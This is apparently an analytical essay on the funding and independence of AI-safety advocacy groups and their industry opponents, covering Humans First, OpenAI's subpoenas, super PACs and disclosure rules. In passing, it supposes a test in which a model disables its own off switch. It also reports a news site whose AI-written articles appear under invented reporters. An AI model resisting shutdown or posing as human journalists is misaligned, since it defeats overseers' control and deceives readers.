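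It matters that so many groups share donors because warnings are weaker evidence when they are not independent. If five people like Otto reached their conclusions separately and all gave a warning, the listener's belief should rise to 70%, but if all five were repeating one report, it should stay at 54%. The hundreds of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map should therefore count as fewer than hundreds of independent witnesses, but as more than one, since many do their own research and disagree about what to do.

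The same discount applies to people with reasons to play down the danger, including Sacks, who is a venture capitalist. Suppose an investor has a 95% chance of calling AI safe if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous should lower that only to 46% after hearing him call it safe. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, grants that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He complains that industry insiders promote the "follow the money" argument while their own motives get less attention.

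Nobody knows the real percentages for any campaigner or donor, and a speaker's pay is only a rough guide to them. A professor with no donors who has predicted disaster for twenty years might resemble Otto more than a campaigner who has often changed her mind does. Jaan Tallinn's call for a halt should be discounted less than most donors' warnings, because it goes against his financial interest.

### When motive is irrelevant

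These discounts apply to testimony, which listeners have to take on trust, but not to arguments, whose steps they can examine. Raji's objection to licences depends on what compliance would cost and who could afford it, and both would be the same if a rival of the big AI companies had paid her to object. Adelstein makes this point about extinction, saying that rich people's agreement that the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it."

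Experiments fall somewhere in between. Suppose a group whose donors worry about AI tests whether a model will disable its own off switch, and finds that it does in 12 out of 100 trials. If the group publishes its method, a laboratory with different funding can repeat the test. If that laboratory gets 11 out of 100, the donors' views are no longer a reason to doubt the result.

Funding may still matter to the overall picture even when a published result can be reproduced. A group might run twenty tests and publish only the most alarming one. Another laboratory could confirm that result, and readers would still get an exaggerated idea of how the model behaves. Researchers can guard against this by announcing their tests in advance and publishing all the results. Donors could require this in their grants, and critics could reasonably ask why they don't.

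The case for a limit campaign usually combines all these kinds of evidence. Whether governments could verify a ban on superintelligence, for example, is partly an engineering question, and an engineer who dislikes the campaign can look for flaws in its answer. A poll showing support for the ban may have used slanted questions, but another pollster can ask them differently. The chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence is much harder to check because nobody has built one. Estimates depend heavily on the judgment of people who have studied the subject, many of them funded by the same few donors. It is reasonable to give those estimates less weight, but not to assume that the chance is zero.

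## Hidden backers and front groups

People can take a speaker's donors into account only if they know who the donors are. A front group prevents this by hiding who created or controls it. Astroturfing means presenting a campaign run by paid organisers as a spontaneous movement of citizens. In 2026 critics accused Humans First, an American group, of being a front group and of astroturfing. In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to find out who was funding its critics. Several groups on the industry's side keep their own donors secret.

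### How to recognise a front group

A sponsor can spend the same amount on astroturfing as on supporting a real grassroots group. Suppose a consultancy pays 40 people $100 each to pose as worried neighbours at a council hearing, while 40 real neighbours ask a foundation for $4,000 to hire coaches to take them to a similar hearing. Only the consultancy is astroturfing, because its crowd lied about who they were and would have stayed at home without the money. PauseAI resembles the real neighbours, since volunteers started it and then looked for grants.

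A coalition can also have wealthy founders without being a front. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, lists its co-founders on its website, so an organisation thinking of joining can see who started it. The co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the businessman Frank McCourt.

Four facts would settle most accusations:

- who incorporated the body
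- who pays for it
- who can dismiss its leaders
- what it told its members

State records usually show who founded a group, and tax returns may partly show who funds it, a year or more later. Who can dismiss the group's leaders matters most for control, because a founder may have left and a donor may have no vote, but leaders have to listen to whoever can replace them. This is also the hardest information to find, since small groups seldom publish their internal rules.

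### Humans First

Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement of ordinary people who wanted more say over AI. Its first big campaign asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies. Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, led the conservative side, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the liberal side.

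That month, about 75 New Yorkers attended one of the group's meetings in a Manhattan church. Half an hour after the meeting began, David Sacks shared an essay on X and called the group "a censorship power play". His post drew over 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, found in his Dossier essay *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated Humans First in California. CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Schachtel concluded that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement because conservatives distrusted their existing organisations. He added that the group's website did not mention its founders, and that its early Instagram posts showed almost only staff of organisations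 close to effective altruism.

Schachtel had the central facts right. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirmed that Zhang, who is CAIS's managing director, and Agarwal registered the group in January. CAIS staff had also asked others in AI safety who could lead the conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs another AI group, recommended Kremer. Transformer had little incentive to help Schachtel's case, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

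Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of Humans First, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and given it an initial loan, which it would repay from individuals' donations. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped create Humans First, denied that CAIS had used him. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he said. He was using "Humans First" to sum up his views by May 2025, around the time he began thinking about a movement. CAIS responded on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better, but that statement doesn't address whether CAIS controlled Humans First.

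Schachtel weakened part of his argument by accepting that Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, might have come to distrust AI independently. He wrote that the organisers had "harvested" these views rather than built them. If so, the conservative opposition was real, and his complaint was about who organised it. He also had little evidence for a plan to censor AI, and the group was mainly campaigning about political donations at the time.

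A month after the church meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, while the liberal half began forming its own organisation. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties, left. In May, Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz. She said he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that CAIS had spun out Humans First before she joined.

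The spin-out may have been legally complete, but CAIS had been involved very recently. CAIS staff registered Humans First at about the time Steinhauser recommended Kremer, and Kremer was leading the conservative side by the public launch. The loan was still unpaid in the summer. Transformer reported that Kremer would not say how large it was and the group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders. A lender who can demand repayment may have more influence than a donor whose gift has already been spent, so the loan's terms matter as well as its size.

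In its first weeks, Humans First looked much like a front group. Employees of a national nonprofit registered it, their employer financed it, and its website did not mention them. But Ornstein told a national broadcaster about CAIS the same week the essay spread, which a group trying to hide its creator would probably not do. It is unclear from the reporting who could dismiss Kremer now.

The charge of astroturfing doesn't fit the later protests well. In July more than 30 people gathered in New Jersey to oppose a data centre planned by CoreWeave. Local residents had already been fighting it at council meetings, and the protesters would probably have opposed it without any national group. Few of them knew anything about Humans First beyond its name, and Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the event, learned about Kremer's past from a journalist that day. But this also means Humans First could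 count people as supporters who had never considered who was behind it.

CAIS has been more open about its part in another campaign. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a petition for a global slowdown, fronted by online video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers combined. Its sign-up form lists CAIS as the organisation that will deliver the signatures to lawmakers.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

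In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas (legal orders to provide evidence), one on the advocacy group Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas from OpenAI. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that they included FLI, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

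The subpoenas demanded information about donors and all communications mentioning Elon Musk, Meta or its founder Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, received a nearly identical subpoena. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also asked the group for its communications with journalists and lawmakers.

OpenAI cited its legal battle with Musk as its reason. Musk co-founded the company, now runs a competitor and had sued over its plan to restructure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether its newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who was paying for their campaigns. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to another report by The Decoder.

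OpenAI made its most specific accusation against CANI, which had supported a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. OpenAI filed a complaint with the state's political ethics regulator, alleging that CANI had broken lobbying laws and had hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from Musk. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh had only filed a brief, and it denied any contact with Musk. Gizmodo reported that the documents OpenAI wanted from Calvin about Musk and Meta did not exist.

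FLI could not answer as simply, because Musk had been its first large donor. It had also funded Encode in 2024, so a funding map could link Musk to Encode through FLI. But by then nearly all of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin's gift, so hardly any of Encode's grant can have come from Musk.

The subpoenas caused harm before anyone had proved anything. According to Particle News, some recipients said that insurers had refused to cover them and that legal work had slowed them down. Without liability insurance, a small group that criticises a large company runs a serious risk, because it must pay its own legal costs if it is sued. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, in a thread quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

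According to OpenAI, a jury later found against Musk and the court affirmed the verdict. The company also points to evidence that Musk coordinated with Zuckerberg to try to undermine it. OpenAI may therefore have been right to suspect that rivals were working against it. But the verdict concerned Musk's claims, and evidence that the two men coordinated doesn't show that either of them paid Encode or the Midas Project. No court appears to have publicly ruled on whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper.

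### When a demand for names becomes intimidation

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against its restructuring, because that would have supported its argument that he was attacking a competitor. Voters and lawmakers also benefit from knowing who pays for a campaign to change the law.

OpenAI could have settled the funding question with a much narrower request, by asking each group only whether Musk, Meta or anyone acting for them had given it money, and how much. A group could answer that in one page, under oath. The groups' conversations with journalists and lawmakers would mostly reveal what OpenAI's critics were planning.

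Broad demands for documents also cost small groups far more, relative to their budgets, than they cost a large company like OpenAI. Suppose a nonprofit has 20,000 emails that might be relevant, and its lawyer charges $400 an hour and can review 50 emails an hour. The review would take 400 hours and cost $160,000, more than half of the $300,000 that PauseAI says it needs to survive for a year.

Donors can have good reasons for staying anonymous. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members faced violence and losing their jobs. People who fund AI campaigns are in much less danger, but an OpenAI employee who gives $200 to Encode might reasonably want to hide the donation from OpenAI. Naming only the large donors, or letting a judge read the full list in private, would protect that employee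 and still reveal a billionaire.

By these standards OpenAI's question was fair, but its subpoenas, as the groups described them, were too broad. Their breadth doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get. But Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the groups that spoke to TechCrunch saw an attempt to intimidate critics. A small group that saw what happened to Encode might well avoid criticising OpenAI.

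Campaigns can also avoid reasonable questions by calling them "intimidation". A group that objects to handing over its emails can still name its main donors voluntarily, and O'Leary's complaint is somewhat justified against any group that won't. If Kremer refuses to tell a reporter how much she owes CAIS, she risks only a sentence in an article.

### The campaigns' opponents

Leading the Future launched the same month that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors, and it has affiliates for each party. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost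 in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future's donors and aims are public, but the industry group still has ways to distance itself from its backers. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections, because Brockman gives in a personal capacity. The AI company Perplexity, which may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If the corporations passed the money on to other firms, the public record would name the donors but not all the final recipients.

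Leading the Future set up Build American AI as a nonprofit to run policy advertisements, and the law lets such a group keep its donors secret, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained. Leading the Future funds it, but others probably do too. Critics call such nonprofits "dark money" groups.

People may have mistaken some pro-industry advertising for ordinary opinion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote articles, most of them pro-industry. Their shortened links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks. Model Republic found at least two dozen such campaigns about AI, only three of which promoted articles that favoured caution. Most of the posts showed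 no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

The tracked links are good evidence that somebody paid, but apart from that one post, they don't identify the client. Model Republic is also an interested party, because OpenAI had subpoenaed its publisher, the Midas Project.

Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes something closer to a classic front. In April 2026 Calvin received an interview request from a "Michael Chen", who said he worked for a news site called *The Wire by Acutus*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, could find no such journalist. He concluded that AI was writing the site's articles, some of which attacked critics of the industry. He also found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC Leading the Future, but wrote only that the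 super PAC "appears" to fund the site. If it does, it has hidden its role behind invented reporters, which is more deceptive than anything known about Humans First. A Targeted Victory employee also claimed, apparently wrongly, that AI had generated some of the people in a Humans First protest photograph.

Innovation Council Action appeared in March 2026, promising to spend $100 million supporting President Trump's AI policy. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, told Fox News that the group would back policymakers who stood with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't" (*New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*). The group is open about its leader and its loyalty to Trump but does not name its donors. Schachtel, who accused Humans First of hiding its backers, is the group's senior policy adviser.

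In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending by the group, and the group's promotional video had 15 views on YouTube. A spokesperson insisted that earlier reports about the group's spending were accurate. A nonprofit of this kind doesn't have to report its finances until it files an annual return, so outsiders couldn't check the donors or the $100 million total.

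The group still did not name its donors in September, when Johnston studied the backlash against people who warn about AI. He collected over 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts behind them and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine surged after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people tied to Innovation Council Action, Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or the White House, but others had no known link to the industry.

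People reacting separately to the same news would also have produced a surge, so the timing is weak evidence of coordination. Because Johnston chose accounts that were spreading these attacks, his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. It does show that some of the most vocal people urging the public to look at who funds campaigns for limits on AI work for groups that hide their own funding.

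Campaigners for AI safety have also kept donors' names private. Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit funded by Anthropic, does not name its other donors, and by spring 2026 it had passed at least $5.5 million from them to super PACs that favour AI safeguards. Those super PACs have to report only the nonprofit's name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Leading the Future's super PAC was then more open about its donors than Public First Action, although the nonprofit lists transparency among its main demands for AI companies.

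Anthropic bars Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, but the gift can still allow the group to spend more of other donors' money on them. A nonprofit of this kind must keep its political spending below half of its total spending. With $60 million from other donors, it could spend just under $30 million on elections. Adding $20 million from Anthropic for public education would raise that limit to just under $40 million.

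| Group | Who set it up | Known money | What outsiders can't see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans First | Two CAIS employees | A loan from CAIS | The size of the loan; any other donors |
| Leading the Future | OpenAI executives and technology investors | $25m each from Andreessen and Horowitz, plus other named donors | Who finally received over $30m |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future | Some from Leading the Future | Any other donors |
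| Innovation Council Action | Taylor Budowich | $100m promised | All of its donors |
| Public First Action | Two former members of Congress | $20m from Anthropic by June 2026 | Most other donors |

None of these groups is known to have published who can dismiss its leaders. Events have partly shown who has influence over Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff revolted, and Hashim and Irwin found that the super PAC had reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

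### Election spending in 2026

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American elections by mid-October. Leading the Future, an industry network, had spent $28.4 million with its affiliates by the same week. That figure leaves out the rest of the industry's side, so the gap between the two sides was probably smaller than it looks. Even so, the industry's side does not seem to have outspent its opponents on candidates, though many people had expected it to when Leading the Future launched with about $100 million.

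Both sides spent most heavily on a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law, and Stan estimates that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

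AI companies and their executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes Anthropic's gifts, so it can't be used to measure opposition to limits on AI.

The safety side's $48 million was slightly more than FLI spent on everything in 2025, but it went to candidates who favour some regulation, few of whom had called for an international ban. Some donors were mainly reacting to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he worried that politicians would be too afraid of the group to speak about AI.

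## Disclosure, refused money and other ways to earn trust

Much of what the public knows about who funds campaigns for limits on AI comes from legally required filings. The law leaves large gaps, though. An American charity, for example, can take $45 million from one donor without naming the donor in its public tax return. Some campaigns do more than the law requires by naming donors, refusing certain money or recruiting supporters from opposed political camps. These steps are useful evidence of independence only if a campaign that had lost its independence would find them hard to copy. Experiments also suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

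### American tax filings

American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Anyone can inspect a return for three years after it is due, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. The return shows income, spending, senior staff's pay and grants to other American organisations.

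Schedule B of Form 990 lists people and organisations that gave $5,000 or more during the year. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity must give the tax authority their names but can leave them out of the public copy. The amounts stay public unless they would identify the donor. Private foundations, which usually spend one family's or company's money, must publish their donors' names. Advocacy nonprofits such as Public First Action don't have to name donors even to the IRS, though they must keep a record of them and provide it if the IRS asks.

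The main argument for this privacy is that donors to unpopular causes may face reprisals, as members of the NAACP did in the 1950s. In 2021 the Supreme Court extended the protection when it struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state's attorney general the names of major donors, which the IRS already collected. The court ruled that this violated the donors' freedom of association, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates California Donor Disclosure Rule on First Amendment Grounds* (2021). Two conservative charities brought the case, but hundreds of groups from across the political spectrum supported them, according to the ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules*. California wanted the names for its own officials, so a law requiring every charity to publish its donors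 would probably be even harder to defend in court.

American filings are least helpful for international campaigns. When a charity gives a large grant to another American organisation, it reports who received it. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023), a charity making a grant abroad must leave out the recipient's name and report details such as the region, purpose and amount. The location of a $300,000 grant to a campaign in Paris would appear only as "Europe", which in these filings includes Greenland and Turkey. An American can therefore support a French campaign through a charity without either name appearing in the charity's public return.

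### Registers in Brussels and Berlin

European lobbying registers do more to identify donors. Joining the EU's register is voluntary in principle, but only registered organisations can meet European commissioners or their private offices. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* require a group that doesn't represent commercial interests to state its total budget and name each contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. Groups report these figures and names themselves, but the register's staff check new applications and can ask for more information.

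The Future Society is a good example of what this adds. About nine-tenths of the itemised money in its American records came through two charities that run donor-advised funds. Its EU entry for 2023, republished by LobbyFacts, names five contributors who together supplied about 96% of its budget.

| Contributor to The Future Society, 2023 | Amount | Share of budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
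| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

The Future Society named the McGovern Foundation even though it didn't have to, since the foundation gave less than 10%. But the entry doesn't identify the owners of DALHAP or the donors behind the Silicon Valley money. The group also gets 10% to 12.5% of its yearly revenue from sponsors of its annual conference, including companies and law firms. None of them has to be named, because each pays only about 1% of the budget.

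The amounts in the public register may also be wrong. FLI's annual report lists its 2023 grant to The Future Society as $365,000, or roughly €340,000 at the time. The Future Society probably copied dollar amounts into a form that asks for euros. The error, if it is one, is small and probably innocent, but it stayed in the register, which relies on self-reporting.

EU auditors have found larger weaknesses. In 2024 they warned that groups funded by third parties could avoid disclosing financial information by claiming to represent only their own or their members' interests, according to Table.Media's *Court of Auditors* (2024). The following year they scored some nongovernmental organisations on transparency. Small ones scored worse than large ones and often failed to disclose donors, according to *Explainer ECA NGO Report April 2025* (2025) from EU-CORD, a network of Christian aid groups.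 A small AI campaign that discloses little may just lack the staff to do the paperwork.

Germany's lobbying law (Bundestag, *Konsolidierte Fassung LobbyRG 2024*, 2024) requires anyone who regularly lobbies the federal parliament or government, or who makes more than 30 contacts in three months, to register. Since March 2024, organisations can no longer refuse to disclose their gifts, according to the law firm Oppenhoff (2024). Each must name every donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its total gifts for the year. Legislators chose that threshold because donors of this size might be able to steer the organisation, according to the legal publisher RuW (2023).

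FLI's entry in Germany's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists the Lightcone Foundation as its main donor. Lightcone gave about €38.46 million in 2025 as an "unrestricted donation", and all other donors together gave between €20,000 and €40,000. FLI also attached its audited accounts. The entry does not show that Lightcone and FLI have had directors in common, or that most of the money probably came from Vitalik Buterin.

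The same entry lists three people who lobby German politicians on FLI's behalf for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it puts FLI's spending on this lobbying at €0 and the staff time at zero. FLI describes the contacts as occasional, so the true figures may be tiny, but with three lobbyists they can hardly be zero.

Under both registers, whether an organisation must name a donor depends on the organisation's size. Someone could have given FLI €3.8 million in 2025 without appearing in the German register, while a group that raised €300,000 would have to name anyone who gave over €30,000. A group with ten equal donors would not have to name any of them, because none would have given more than 10%.

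### What intermediaries still hide

Suppose a rich American wants to support a campaign in Paris and pays $1 million into a donor-advised fund. The fund gives $300,000 to an American regranting organisation, which passes $250,000 on to the campaign.

| Payment or filing | What the public can see |
| --- | --- |
| The donor pays into the fund | A $1 million gift, without a name |
| The fund pays the regranter | Both organisations and the amount |
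| The regranter pays the campaign | $250,000 to an unnamed organisation in Europe |
| The campaign registers in Brussels | The regranter's name, if its grant exceeded 10% of the campaign's budget |

Each organisation has obeyed the law, but a member of the European Parliament who looks up the campaign will see the regranter and probably not check who funds it.

FLI's payments to Silicon Valley Community Foundation show how much the wording of a filing matters. Kindora lists the final recipients of one $2.47 million payment, including Encode, The Elders and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. For another payment, of $10 million, the only stated purpose is charitable work in support of FLI's mission. According to Kindora's page on Lightcone, Lightcone has made three payments totaling $20.75 million to the same charity, with similarly vague descriptions.

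Funders can solve much of this problem by publishing their grants. Open Philanthropy published its grants to FLI with dates and amounts, so nobody had to rely on FLI to find out about them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes most of its recommendations. Critics have used these disclosures to build their funding maps, which gives other donors a reason to disclose less.

### Seven organisations compared

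The table compares seven organisations using what they or their funders have made public. "Not established" means the point is open, so it is not evidence that an organisation lacks a policy or is hiding something.

| Organisation | Named donors | Amounts | Audited accounts | Conflict-of-interest policy | Refused sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI | Lightcone, Buterin, Musk, Tallinn | Exact for Lightcone | Published for 2023 to 2025 | Published | AI companies, Big Tech, governments |
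| French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) | Four private funders and an EU programme, plus one unnamed foundation | Longview's recommended $2 million | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| The Future Society | Five for 2023 | Yes, for those five | Not established | Not established | Not established; conference sponsors include companies |
| Stop Killer Robots | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation and United Peace International; the private donors behind the first are anonymous | Totals by type of donor for 2020–21 | Promised for 2024–25 | Not established | Not established |
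| PauseAI | Not established | Total spending since 2023 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| ControlAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Center for AI Safety | Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as named by others | Over $12 million from Coefficient | Not established | Not established | Not established |

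The table has too many open cells to rank the seven. It shows that FLI, which critics attack more than most, has published a lot about itself. Stop Killer Robots released its report for the year to March 2025 with a note that the audited statement would follow. An audit wouldn't identify the campaign's anonymous donors, because auditors check whether the accounts are accurate and don't require every donor to be named.

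An earlier version of FLI's finances page gave rounded, unaudited percentages for spending in 2024, but it also stated that individual and new donors had given only $85,000. The current page gives exact, audited spending for 2025 but no amount for those donors, only the total number of donations since 2014. Readers have to open the accounts to see how little donors other than Lightcone gave in 2025.

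### Refusing money from companies and governments

Besides AI companies' money, FLI refuses donations from Big Tech and from any government.

FLI's records for 2025 support its refusal, and few organisations can document one so well. It reported to the German register that it had received no public grants above €10,000. According to its audited accounts, donors other than Lightcone gave less than $37,000 in total, so AI companies could not have given more than that.

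But the refusal covers only donations, so FLI could still benefit from AI companies through Lightcone's investments. At the end of 2022, Lightcone held most of its wealth in publicly traded securities, and an ordinary fund that tracks the American stock market has large holdings in Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company. If Lightcone owns such a fund, FLI's future budget grows when those companies do well. Lightcone could resolve this by publishing its holdings or selling any shares in companies whose donations FLI refuses.

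The refusal doesn't affect the ties that at least two FLI directors have to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn owns part of Anthropic, and Viktoriya Krakovna, another director listed in FLI's 2024 tax filing on ProPublica, has worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. FLI pays neither of them, and their experience is probably useful to it. FLI's page also leaves open whether it would accept a gift from an Anthropic employee, which may soon matter more than gifts from Anthropic itself.

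Refusing money is more impressive when an organisation needs it. FLI can run on Lightcone's money, so it loses little by turning down an AI company, and it may never have received such an offer. If PauseAI turned down $300,000, it would give up the money it needs to survive for a year. An organisation could make its refusals more convincing by publishing a list of the offers it has rejected, perhaps without naming the donors.

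### Conflict-of-interest rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers directors, officers, committee members and staff. For the board, it works like this:

1. A director who becomes aware of a potential conflict tells the board. If the director doesn't, a colleague who knows about it should.
2. The director gives the board the relevant facts and leaves the room.
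3. The others decide whether a conflict exists.
4. If it does, the director can provide more information but must leave again before the final discussion and vote.
5. The minutes record the conflict, the decision, who was present and how they voted.

The policy's definition of a potential conflict covers personal and professional interests as well as money, and even the appearance that an interest might influence someone. By this definition, Tallinn's shares would be a potential conflict whenever FLI decides what to say about Anthropic. The policy's exception for "tenuous or remote" interests, such as a small holding through a mutual fund, does not cover his stake.

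The rest of the policy fits campaigning less well. Its stated purpose is to protect FLI when it considers a transaction that might benefit a director. The other directors must ask whether the transaction is fair and the most advantageous one available, which makes sense for an office lease but not for an open letter. Directors must also list, every year, their interests in organisations with which FLI "has a relationship". Because FLI refuses Anthropic's money, a director could reasonably think the two have no relationship and leave Anthropic shares off the form.

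If FLI applied the policy strictly, Tallinn and Krakovna would both step aside from decisions about AI companies because of their ties to such companies, leaving only the two Tegmarks and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, to decide. FLI could widen that group by adding directors who have no stake in AI companies, no salary from FLI and no family on the board.

Outsiders can read the policy but not the minutes, so they can't tell how often anyone has recused themselves. FLI could publish a yearly count of declared conflicts and recusals without revealing what the board discussed.

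The earlier finances page stated that donors did not influence FLI's positions "with the exception of" Tallinn. The current page only implies this exception.

### Small donors and unlikely allies

Campaigns often mention how many people have given to them, but independence depends more on how the money is divided. Economists measure concentration in a market by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. The same method gives an "effective number" of donors:

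effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

where each *s* is one donor's share of the total. Ten equal donors count as ten, but if one gives nearly everything, the number is close to one however many others there are. FLI's effective number for 2025 is 1.0, despite its 1,800 donations over the years. The Future Society's for 2023 is about 4.2 if each named contributor counts as one donor. If the Silicon Valley money was really FLI's, the number falls to 3.3, so an intermediary can make a group look less dependent than it is.

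PauseAI would need 3,000 people giving $100 each to survive for a year. No single donor could threaten its survival by leaving, so it would be protected from one rich person's wishes. The donors could still influence it as a group. People often give in response to alarming news, so a campaign that depends on their donations may learn to send more of it and be tempted to exaggerate.

A campaign can also earn trust through a broad list of supporters. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and several union bodies. These groups disagree about most of American politics and have their own members and donors. One AI-safety funder would struggle to buy the support of them all, and the American Federation of Teachers, for example,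 would risk its standing with teachers if it sold its support.

The 42 logos represent fewer than 42 independent judgments. FLI is one of the endorsers and has funded another, the Center for Humane Technology. The Project Liberty Institute belongs to an initiative founded by Frank McCourt, who also co-founded the coalition behind the declaration. Common Cause appears twice, once for its California branch. A sceptical reader could exclude the endorsers that have taken money from the organisers, and the list would still be politically broad.

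Even a signatory with no ties to the organisers may have its own reasons to sign. A union may support limits on AI mainly to protect jobs, and a church group because it worries about children and chatbots. Their support shows that groups without an AI-safety donor find the demands acceptable. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, because many of these groups have no special knowledge of the subject.

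### Which safeguards are hard to fake

A safeguard is good evidence of independence if independent campaigns adopt it much more often than captured ones do, so steps that captured campaigns can easily take are weak evidence. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaign is independent. If 90% of independent campaigns and 80% of captured ones publish a conflict-of-interest policy, finding one should raise the reader's estimate only to 53%. If 30% of independent campaigns but only 5% of captured ones have publicly defied their largest donor, seeing a campaign do so should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

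| Safeguard | What outsiders can check | How a captured campaign could imitate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing AI companies' money | Accounts and registers that name donors | Take money from the companies' shareholders or staff |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | The text, but seldom its use | Adopt the same text |
| Many small donors | Their share of income | Advertise the number of gifts and not their value |
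| Signatories from opposed camps | Each signatory's own funding | Pay some of them, or make the text too vague to oppose |
| Acting against a major donor's interests | What the campaign did and what the donor stood to lose | Pick a quarrel over something minor |

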